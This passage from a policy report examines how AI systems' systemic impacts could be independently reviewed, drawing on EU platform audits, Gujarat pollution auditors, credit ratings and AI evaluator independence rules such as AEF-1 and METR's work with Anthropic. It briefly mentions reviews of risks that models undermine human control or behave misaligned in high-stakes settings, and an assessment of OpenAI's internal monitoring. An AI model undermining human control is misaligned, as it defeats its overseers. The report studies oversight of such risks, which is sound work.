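*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. The correlations between the models' errors were between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. This suggests that buying from three companies may not provide three independent opinions. However, the correlations do not measure how much of the agreement comes from the models' shared training. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, and a surprising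 event will make sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction even when they work independently.

For the ten banks, a reviewer could avoid much of this difficulty by using the files of past borrowers who repaid in full. If all ten systems would have refused one of these borrowers, all ten are plainly wrong about that person. The test would still miss people no bank had ever lent to.

Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that sharing a model can benefit applicants on average, because those who receive offers get more of them and can choose. For example, a borrower whom all ten banks accept can shop around. An average can hide the harm to borrowers whom all ten refuse and who are left without a loan, so a reviewer should look at those borrowers separately.

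Banks may create this problem even if none of them is careless. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with showing that a shared scoring method can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgements would. For many tasks, though, several equally accurate models reach different decisions about the same person. Banks might therefore be able to use different models without making worse loans, and a reviewer could ask whether they had tried.

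### What financial regulators can see

Regulators can run exercises across many firms, which a reviewer inside one bank cannot do. In a typical stress test, a regulator checks whether each bank could survive a severe recession. In a system-wide exercise, the regulator also examines how firms' reactions affect one another. In its system-wide exercise on private markets, the Bank of England planned to study how banks and other financial institutions would respond to the same shock (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

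A similar exercise for the ten banks might begin with a false rumour about a widely held bond. Suppose each bank's AI system would sell $2 billion of the bond that day, and each bank reports that the market can easily absorb its sale. If the market can absorb only $5 billion a day, each report is reasonable by itself, but together the banks would try to sell $20 billion and the price would collapse. The regulator would find this out by adding up the figures from all ten banks, since each bank knows only its own.

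The Bank of England has begun to apply such methods to AI. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter of 1 April, one of its deputy governors rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. The Bank was working on scenarios for AI's effects on the economy and markets, and on simulations of when AI trading agents might all move in the same direction. Breeden reported that financial firms did not yet appear to be using advanced AI in ways that would create systemic risk, but that the risks would probably grow, "potentially rapidly". The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets, where the invented developer's product would operate.

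By July the Bank saw "a significant increase in the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational vulnerabilities", according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*. This was partly because frontier models were getting better at exploiting software flaws. That risk differs from the risk of ten banks relying on one model, but the two can combine if an attacker finds a flaw in the model the banks share.

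Oversight of critical suppliers deals with dependence more directly. In July 2026, Britain named its first four, the cloud providers Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle (Claims Journal, *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others*, 2026). The head of one of the three regulators that oversee them said that one fault at a supplier used by thousands of firms could "reverberate across the financial system" (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). In November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three others, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The Treasury could also designate a supplier of AI services if its failure would threaten financial stability.

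At a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026, European officials indicated that specialist AI developers could come under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). But designating them may not give regulators full control. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much power European regulators would have over cloud providers, even though their list included some of the companies' EU subsidiaries. If a developer keeps its models and engineers in the United States, inspectors may have little to examine at its European office.

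Regulators also lack much of the information they need. According to the FSB, dependence on suppliers and correlations in markets are "particularly difficult to monitor" because data are limited and AI systems are opaque and keep changing. A Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of British financial firms found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of "high-materiality" systems, broadly those that matter most to a firm (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Those systems could depend on dozens of suppliers or just one. To estimate the chance of a joint failure, the regulators would need to know which supplier, model version and backup each firm uses.

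### Which claims a reviewer could settle today

The developer in the invented case might make all the claims in this table in one assessment, but a reviewer could not treat them all the same way.

| Claim | What a reviewer can do now | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| "Only twelve people can change the ministry's system" | Verify it | Access to permissions and logs at the developer and the ministry |
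| "The ministry can manage without us for a month" | Verify it, within the limits of a trial | A trial at the ministry |
| "The model has no secret loyalty" | Look for evidence against it and check the reasoning | Training data and records of who could alter the model |
| "Our product does not weaken democratic control" | Check the reasoning | Clear assumptions and evidence about the ministry and the courts |
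| "Our in-house model gives us no lead over our rivals" | Verify it only with data from several developers | Comparable tests of all their unreleased models |
| "A fault would stop payments at no more than three banks" | Verify it only with data from all ten banks | Supplier maps, failure dates and a joint exercise |
| "A good borrower refused by one bank can go to another" | Verify it only with data from all ten banks | The same test cases, run through every bank's system |

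Checking the reasoning behind a claim doesn't verify the claim, but it can still be demanding. A reviewer could ask the developer to define "democratic control", name the courts and officials that would restrain the ministry, and say what evidence would change the developer's mind. If the developer relied on the tribunal as a safeguard, the reviewer could point out that it can hear only one case for every 20 investigations. The developer might have a good answer, but it could no longer treat the tribunal's existence as sufficient.

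The claim about rivals shows that power, like fragility, can't always be assessed from inside one company. An evaluator with full access to a developer could measure its private model precisely and still not know whether a competitor had a better one. To find out, someone would have to run the same tests at every leading developer, and the developers would have to trust that person not to share the results.

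The claims about banks call for a supervisor, or for a reviewer to whom all ten banks agree to send their data.

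## What audits of large platforms' systemic-risk assessments have shown

The closest working precedent for reviewing systemic-impact assessments is the auditing of the largest online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires companies such as Meta, TikTok and Amazon to assess the risks their services pose to society and to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. Two rounds of audits are public, and companies began publishing a third in late 2026. The reports show the results of requiring outside review of broad social judgements before anyone has agreed how to check them.

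### From risk assessment to published audit

The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires each of them to identify and assess the systemic risks that come from the design, functioning or use of its service. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, civic debate, public health and children. "Systemic" therefore means something different here than it does in banking or in the EU's Code for AI models.

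Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks it has found, for example by changing its recommendation algorithm or hiring more moderators who can read Polish.

Under Article 37, an auditor checks whether the company has complied with these and dozens of other duties, such as labelling advertisements and answering complaints. The company must give the auditor access to its data, staff, premises and computer systems. The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to respond in writing. It may reject a recommendation but must explain why and say what it will do instead.

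Article 42 requires the company to publish the risk assessment, the audit report and its response to the audit. The company may remove confidential information and anything that could endanger security or harm users from the published versions. The European Commission and a national regulator still receive the complete reports, along with the company's reasons for the removals.

A further law, Delegated Regulation 2024/436, sets the audit rules. Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", meaning a high but not absolute level of confidence. They choose their own samples, and the company may not interfere. A negative conclusion on any duty makes the overall opinion negative. But the regulation leaves auditors to decide how to judge whether a company has met each duty. Zornetta (2026) reports in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that large audit firms objected during the consultation, arguing that audits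 would be hard to compare and might be less independent if each firm developed its own criteria.

### Who may audit, and who did

An auditor must not have sold the company non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it. It may audit the same company for no more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, and may replace it after a single audit.

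In the first round, published in late 2024, the companies mostly chose large accounting firms.

| Auditor | Services audited in the first round |
|---|---|
| EY | Apple's App Store, Facebook, Instagram, Google Maps, Google Play, Google Search, Google Shopping, YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat |
| Deloitte | Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn, Zalando |
| KPMG | AliExpress, Amazon, TikTok |
| FTI Consulting | X |
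| Holistic AI | Wikipedia |

Zornetta notes that many of the accounting firms already had business relationships with the platforms they audited. Of these 19 services, only AliExpress and X changed auditors for the second round, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

### Why almost everyone fails overall

Zornetta's figures for the first round cover 1,305 duties across the 19 services. Auditors found companies compliant with 1,063 of them, partly compliant with 93 and non-compliant with 39. They gave no conclusion on the other 110, in 53 cases because the Commission was investigating and in 57 because they could not get enough evidence. In the key to an app store audit that Google (2025) published, "partly compliant" is classed as a kind of negative opinion.

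The second round of audit reports came out in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services, including some that KPMG audited. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, the pornography site Stripchat received a positive one, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Two more services, the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published an audit by December 2025. For the first round, Compact's *From regulation to reality* gives 18 negative overall opinions out of 19, but KPMG's later figure of 84% implies 16.

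These overall opinions make the companies look worse than the individual conclusions do. If a company had an independent 6% chance of failing each of 60 duties, it would meet all of them, and so avoid a negative overall opinion, only about 2% of the time (0.94⁶⁰). A reader who sees only a negative overall opinion cannot tell whether the company sent some notices late or ignored a threat to an election.

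KPMG also reports that the share of negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds. Companies had a year to fix problems, so some of the improvement is probably real. But the percentages exclude duties on which auditors gave no conclusion, so the share also falls when an auditor declines to judge a duty that the company has failed. Auditors marked X non-compliant on nine duties in the first round and none in the second, after X had changed auditors. The overall opinion on X was still negative in the second round, which KPMG attributes to the number of open Commission investigations.

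It is harder to find out what companies removed from the public versions of their reports. Google's report is labelled "Non-Confidential Version", for instance, but nobody appears to have counted the removals across companies or sorted them by reason. The Commission could, since it holds both versions of every report.

### What auditors made of the risk assessments

The results on Articles 34 and 35 are the ones relevant to a systemic-impact assessment. In KPMG's figures for the second round, auditors' confidence varied with the kind of duty.

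| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks, 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how algorithms, moderation, advertising and data use affect them, 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents, 34(3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks, 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were far more willing to give an unqualified positive opinion on record-keeping than on the assessment itself. Their comments on the assessment were also mostly about paperwork. Albert found that at least three first-round auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature requires an extra risk assessment. None of the three told the company that a particular feature should have had one, which would have required them to decide for themselves what counts as a "critical impact".

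FTI Consulting went further in its audit of X, finding that the company had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X told FTI that it had assessed data risks separately but could not produce the document. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a way of reducing risk, and FTI thought X should also have considered the risk of leaving the posts up.

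X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently. It then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG. In the first round of audits, auditors taking the same approach had given no opinion on the main risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

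The auditors justify their silence by arguing that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for this and points out that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully. He is right that unseen evidence is a poor reason for silence, because an auditor can state what the available evidence shows and add that the regulator may know more. FTI reached conclusions about X while an investigation was open. Albert suggests that the other firms were also worried about legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. If so, a law could require auditors to give an opinion and protect those who give an honest one.

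### Checking facts and checking judgements

Auditors tested some things directly. Deloitte applied Zalando's own method to the company's internal data and got different numbers from those Zalando had published. It also found errors in Booking.com's reported number of government orders about illegal products. It could not verify LinkedIn's transparency report at all, because the company had not documented the systems that produced it. Zornetta found that direct checks of samples like these were more common than checks of a company's internal controls, though most auditors still relied heavily on material the companies supplied.

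Auditors rarely applied the same scepticism to judgements about risk. Holznagel describes how EY inspected the criteria and thresholds YouTube used to score each risk. The audit report does not make clear whether EY questioned these criteria or formed its own view of the risks. EY also stated that it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in audits of TikTok and LinkedIn.

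Companies also supplied many of the benchmarks. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation and left Meta to define ambiguous terms. The Act requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely manner, which Meta defined as within 72 hours. Platforms must also suspend people who frequently post plainly illegal content, and Meta set the threshold at seven violations in a year. EY could check whether Meta met these standards, but Holznagel found no instance in which EY told Meta that a definition was too lenient. Publishing the definitions at least let outsiders criticise them.

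The companies and auditors had little official guidance. As late as September 2026, *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) described methods for the risk assessments and their audits as missing. But auditors can set standards themselves. FTI, for example, used readability tests to judge whether X's terms and conditions were written in plain language. Pornhub refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that age checks would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected these reasons in the third round, as Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

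Liberties, a civil-liberties group, compared the first two rounds of risk assessments and found no meaningful change in how companies described and addressed threats to elections and civic debate.

### What the Commission found

In some cases the Commission found problems that auditors had missed or declined to judge. FTI criticized X on other points but concluded that it gave outside researchers the access to public data that the Act requires. The Commission had already made the opposite preliminary finding, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly over that access.

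KPMG gave no opinion on AliExpress's main risk duties in the first round of audits. In July 2026, about 20 months after that audit appeared, the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to deal adequately with unsafe and counterfeit goods. The Commission found, among other things, that AliExpress had underestimated the number of illegal products by relying on a single measure that covered only part of its moderation (Ernicke, *Digital Services Act*). An auditor willing to question the company's method might have found this much sooner. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it had invested heavily in assessing and reducing risks (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). Earlier in 2026, the Commission had fined Temu €200 million for similar breaches.

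Auditors can warn the public earlier than the regulator does. FTI published its criticism of X's risk assessments in 2024. By December 2025, two years after opening its investigation, the Commission had still not ruled on those assessments. An early warning does, however, require auditors who are willing to reach a conclusion and a company that does not replace them with auditors who are unwilling to do so.

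### Meta's assessment in India

The Act guarantees the public at least an edited version of each audit. Meta had no duty to publish the results when it commissioned the law firm Foley Hoag to assess its effect on human rights in India. Critics had accused the company, then called Facebook, of helping to spread hate speech and incitement to violence there. Foley Hoag began in late 2019 and interviewed 40 campaigners, academics and journalists, according to Access Now's *Meta Human Rights*. By January 2022 Meta had still not published the results. JURIST's *Civil society questions Facebook for delaying India human rights impact assessment report* (2022) reported concerns that the company was narrowing the report's scope by raising technical objections and demanding more data.

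In July 2022 Meta published its own four-page summary of the assessment, which described risks "caused by third parties", such as people who incite violence, and mentioned recommendations without disclosing them. The most contentious allegation was that Meta went easy on hateful content that favoured India's ruling party in order to protect its business in India, a large market from which the government could exclude it. Time quotes the summary as stating that Foley Hoag "did not assess or reach conclusions" about whether such bias existed. Without the full report, readers could not tell whether Foley Hoag lacked the evidence, chose not to address the question or had no mandate to do so.

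Meta said it did not agree with every finding but that such reports helped it address the most important problems. Alaphia Zoyab of Luminate, a group that campaigns on technology policy, told Time that Facebook "may as well have published a few blank pages". Meta said it had to balance publication against "legitimate security concerns", and it told Human Rights Watch (2022) that it had no plans to publish more.

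Security could be a good reason to hide the identities of people who had criticised the government or violent groups. It is a weaker reason to withhold every recommendation, because many could presumably have been published without identifying anyone. Article 19's *Meta* proposed that the company publish an edited version of the full report and have future assessments written so that it could publish them in full.

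### From platforms to AI deployments

The Digital Services Act began to cover AI chatbots directly on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The designation covers ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI will have to assess the systemic risks of that function and pay for an audit. These duties start four months after designation, so no such audit exists yet.

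The hypothetical case would fall outside the Act because the developer's system has far fewer users than the Act's threshold of 45 million. Its users are bank staff and civil servants, and the stronger version has no users outside the company. A law for such deployments would need a different threshold, such as the number of people whose money or benefits depend on the system.

The Act's sequence of steps would still work well. The developer could be required to revise its assessment before any update likely to have a critical impact on the banks or the claimants, and to answer each of the auditor's recommendations in public. An auditor could also recalculate the ministry's figures, as Deloitte did with Zalando's. If the ministry reported that officials had overruled the system in 10% of cases, the auditor could recount the cases from the files.

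Letting the audited organisation set its own benchmarks could do serious harm here. Suppose the ministry promises to review disputed refusals "promptly" and defines this as within 60 days. If reviews take 55 days, an auditor who accepts the definition will report full compliance while claimants go almost two months without money. A regulator could prevent this by publishing its own standard. The Commission issued guidelines on protecting children online in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their practices with them. A regulator could fairly easily write a similar guideline on how soon a person must review an automated refusal, but one on how much power a ministry may gain would be much harder to write.

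The auditors' reluctance to judge algorithms would also matter more at the ministry. An audit of an online marketplace can cover sellers, refunds and complaints without giving an opinion on the recommendation system, but an audit of the ministry would miss its main subject if it gave no opinion on how the model picks people to investigate. Outsiders would also be less likely to notice the gap, because the public cannot log in to the ministry's system. Anyone can open a Facebook account and test its settings. Campaigners who did so found that users who turned off personalised recommendations did not stay opted out, a problem EY's audit did not mention.

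Separate audits of the ten banks would not show that they all rely on one developer. Under the Digital Services Act, regulators publish a yearly overview of the most common risks platforms report. A similar overview of the banks' assessments would reveal their shared dependence only if the banks had to name their suppliers.

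## Does it matter who chooses and pays the reviewer?

X could replace FTI after a critical audit because the Digital Services Act lets companies choose their own auditors. X may have had other reasons for the change, but an auditor that expects to lose clients by criticising them has a motive to hold back.

### The parts of independence

A reviewer can be independent of a company in one respect and dependent on it in another. Suppose the developer in the invented case hires a reviewer to examine its hold over the ministry. If the developer selects the reviewer and pays the fee, it can pick the candidate least likely to object and reward a favorable review with more work. If it sets the questions, it can ask whether the system selects the right claimants and leave out whether the ministry could manage without the system. If it controls the text, it can cut an awkward finding. If it can end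 the engagement, the reviewer may hold back criticism to avoid being dismissed.

The reviewer's own circumstances matter too. A reviewer who owns shares in the developer, hopes to work there or has a close friend on the team under review could lose something by being harsh. Reviewers without protection from retaliation may also keep quiet because they fear being sued or losing access to models they need for other research.

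Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. For example, a reviewer who refuses the fee may still want to be invited back.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best causal evidence on this question comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly selected about half of 473 plants and changed the rules for them. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

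The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the plants under the new rules. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, set to cover the cost of proper measurement. Engineers then visited a random sample of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall relative to the usual spread of readings, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully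 on the plants that had not hired them. This suggests that the false reports came from the auditors' incentives and not from a few dishonest people.

The researchers changed selection, payment and checking together, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. A law that introduced only central payment, for example, might not produce the same results.

The comparison with factory pollution is also limited because, as Cotra argues, researchers have no settled way to measure the risk that a model will undermine human control. An engineer can measure the same chimney again with the same kind of instrument and find that the auditor's figure was too low, but nobody can check a risk estimate this way. METR and Anthropic looked at the same evidence about automated research and were both unsure what it meant. Two honest reviewers could therefore disagree, so disagreement would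 not show a regulator that a reviewer was dishonest. Paying for accuracy might even do harm if a second reviewer's opinion is the only benchmark, because the first reviewer would earn the bonus by guessing what the second will say.

Some claims in a systemic-impact assessment are much more like the pollution readings. Suppose a reviewer reports that 1% of the ministry's refusals were wrong, when the true figure is 20%. A second team that checked 20 refusals at random would expect to find four mistakes. If the 1% figure were correct, the chance of finding four or more would be less than one in 20,000. So even a small re-check could expose a badly false report, provided that experts can agree on which refusals were wrong.

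The number of firms and auditors also matters, as do the regulator's legal powers. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while there are only about five frontier developers and perhaps a dozen organisations that evaluate them. The plants could not refuse an audit, and the regulator could punish them for a bad result. A developer that has agreed to a voluntary review could withdraw if it disliked the reviewer it was randomly assigned.

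### Changing the payer and changing the auditor

The history of credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. In the early 1970s, the rating agency Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while its rival Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until 1974, when it too began to charge the companies. Its ratings then rose to match Moody's. They rose for bonds where the agency had most to gain from pleasing the company, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. This pattern is what a conflict of interest would produce, although the switch was not a randomised experiment and a higher rating is not necessarily wrong.

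A popular remedy in company auditing is to make companies change auditors after a set number of years, and the Digital Services Act does the same after ten. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms at least every nine years since 1975. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that a new firm worked about 17% more hours than normal in its first year and charged about 16% less, then recovered the discount through higher fees. Audit quality was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. Under rotation, the company still chooses and pays its auditor, and the new auditor knows less about the company. An AI evaluator would probably need even longer to get to know a company, so rotation alone looks like a poor remedy here.

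### Rules that evaluators have written

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve organisations, founded and chaired by one of its members, Transluce. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the Forum published its standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Evaluators must not be under the organisational or financial control of the company whose system they evaluate. They must disclose potential conflicts of interest and state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

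The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 goes further. Its signatories set five conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. Frontier companies should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.
2. Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
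3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the board without going through management. Companies may redact only to protect a short list of critical interests, such as security and customers' sensitive information, and only within a time limit.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Protection should cover lawsuits, and evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding.
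5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including candid private conversations with staff, with exceptions for the sensitive data of customers and other outsiders.

Brundage and colleagues discuss many of the same issues in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but focus more on how companies select auditors and what auditors do before and after an audit. They want standard terms of engagement so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

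| Issue | AEF-1 | Open letter | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and equity | The assessed company may not control the evaluator; the evaluator must disclose a competitor's stake in it | No ownership or governance by frontier companies | Mandatory disclosure of financial relationships |
| Income from the company | No financial control by the assessed company | No other significant business; no pay that depends on findings | Disclosure, and urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent |
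| Past and future jobs | Disclosure of simultaneous employment | Disclosure and mitigation of conflicts in general | Waiting periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing |
| Fear of retaliation | No remedy for the fear of losing future access, according to Bak-Coleman | Protection from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding | Legal protection for auditors who follow good practice |

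The main differences concern competitors and timing. The letter rules out ownership by any frontier company, whereas AEF-1 prohibits control only by the company under review. AEF-1 considers employment only at a single moment, while the waiting periods in *Frontier AI Auditing* would also cover an evaluator who left the company last month or joins it next month. The letter's ban on "significant" business is stricter than requiring disclosure, but evaluators and companies could disagree about what counts as significant.

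Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the most detailed published criticism of AEF-1, describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his sister shares in a company, takes funding from a charity whose founder invested in that company, and accepts a job offer from the company during the evaluation. No specific question on the checklist would catch any of this. Established policies cover a longer period. The journal *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before submission.

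Bak-Coleman also gives real examples. Someone who co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating OpenAI's GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to that model's documentation. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent Goodfire from assessing Anthropic's main competitor. These examples show that an evaluator can comply with AEF-1 and still have a conflict of interest, but not that a conflict changed any finding.

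The rules also govern the people who wrote them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post by Bak-Coleman (2026), describes links among the Forum's members and between them and the industry. A METR board member, for instance, was once a founding adviser to Transluce, and the chief executive of another member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Many members have also grown with money from the same group of donors. These ties weaken the letter's second condition in practice. If a developer admits three evaluators whose staff trained together and whose money comes from the same foundations, it may get closer to one independent opinion than three.

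### METR at Anthropic

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations, including from the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, once described a looser policy, under which the organisation was open to such donations if they came from people below senior level and made up less than half its funding. METR is also well funded. Its *Updates* record about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026.

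Some of METR's donors have links to the AI industry. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters, and that fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round. A donor who wants Anthropic to be safe may also profit if it succeeds. Large donors with a strong interest in AI safety and no such links would be hard to find, but METR's readers should know about these links.

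METR relies on free use of companies' models for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Under Anthropic's own test of independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The free use makes the second condition harder to meet. If Anthropic withdrew the offer, METR could pay for much of that use itself, but it could not buy the internal data and the interviews. It therefore depends more on access to those than on the free models.

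METR reduces this dependence by working with several developers. It has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and in October 2026 it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, carried out with a Redwood Research employee. If Anthropic expelled METR, it would still have work from other developers, but it would be in more trouble if they took the expulsion as a warning about what METR might publish about them.

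Personal ties are harder to manage. SE Gyges criticises the social ties, and METR has disclosed that it also shared a research centre, Constellation, with some AI companies' staff. Its team at Anthropic now works in the company's offices. Long contact helps evaluators understand what they see and makes candid conversations easier, but it may also make criticising people they have lunch with unpleasant. One evaluator on the November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to Bak-Coleman, who cites METR's disclosures. METR still answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment, which was accurate but did not address the job talks.

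Anthropic's control over the published text narrowed within a few weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, but it removed most of the key evidence. Anthropic removed more under the terms that gave it less control, probably because the later team saw much more sensitive data, while the October review drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report.

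METR has also published findings critical of Anthropic. In its review of the February risk report, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and loosely worded to support much of a conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator trying only to please Anthropic would not have written either review. The reviews cannot show, however, whether METR would have been harsher with nothing to lose. In Gujarat, engineers could compare an auditor's figures with their own, but nobody with similar access has repeated METR's work.

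### A paid evaluator

Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly if the field is to grow. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the results, as well as separate grants or investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of Apollo's evaluation of it.

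These terms protect some aspects of the reviewer's independence well. The ban on side grants prevents a developer from hiding a reward to the reviewer in an unrelated research grant. Recusal is stronger than disclosure because it removes the conflicted person, while disclosure leaves readers to work out how the conflict affected the review.

The main weakness is that the client decides whether to hire the evaluator again, which can influence the result even when the fee does not depend on the findings. Apollo's published norms set no limit on the share of its income that may come from one developer. Losing a client that provides 5% of its income would be manageable for an evaluator, but losing one that provides 60% might force it to dismiss much of its staff. The norms also do not mention a waiting period before Apollo researchers can join a company they have evaluated.

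OpenAI chose Apollo for its pilot, can redact what Apollo publishes and can decide afterwards whether to continue. Apollo is in much the same position as METR on these points, although only one of them charges for its work. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure but does not prove that a reviewer is independent.

### Whether strict rules would leave enough reviewers

Few people know enough about frontier models to evaluate them from the inside, and many of them learned to do so at the companies being reviewed. METR's founder has acknowledged that AI companies' salaries make recruitment harder. A rule that excluded everyone with recent industry ties and barred evaluators from later taking industry jobs could leave the work to people who are independent but know little about it.

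How many experts a conflict-of-interest rule excludes depends on which ties it covers. Suppose 60 people could do the review, and 40 of them have worked for one of five frontier developers in the past four years, eight at each. A ban on recent ties to any frontier developer would leave 20 people. A ban on recent ties to the developer under review would leave 52, but 32 of them would have worked for its competitors and might have reasons to be too harsh, such as shares in a competitor. An expert who sold those shares could still do the review, without that conflict.

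According to Bak-Coleman, two American heart associations let panel members with ties to a company whose product is affected, or to a competitor, join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations concerned. An AI review could use a similar compromise, letting a former employee explain how the developer's logs work while others decide what can be concluded from them. An evaluator could also pay departing staff during a waiting period before they join a developer, which would cost money but would not reduce the expertise available for reviews.

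The objection is weaker for power and fragility, because the extra specialists needed there seldom come from AI developers. A payments engineer may well have worked for one of the ten banks, though, so conflict-of-interest rules would have to cover a system's users as well as its developer. Scarcity also doesn't justify letting the company choose the reviewer, because even if only ten people are qualified, someone else can choose among them.

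### Who would control a common pool

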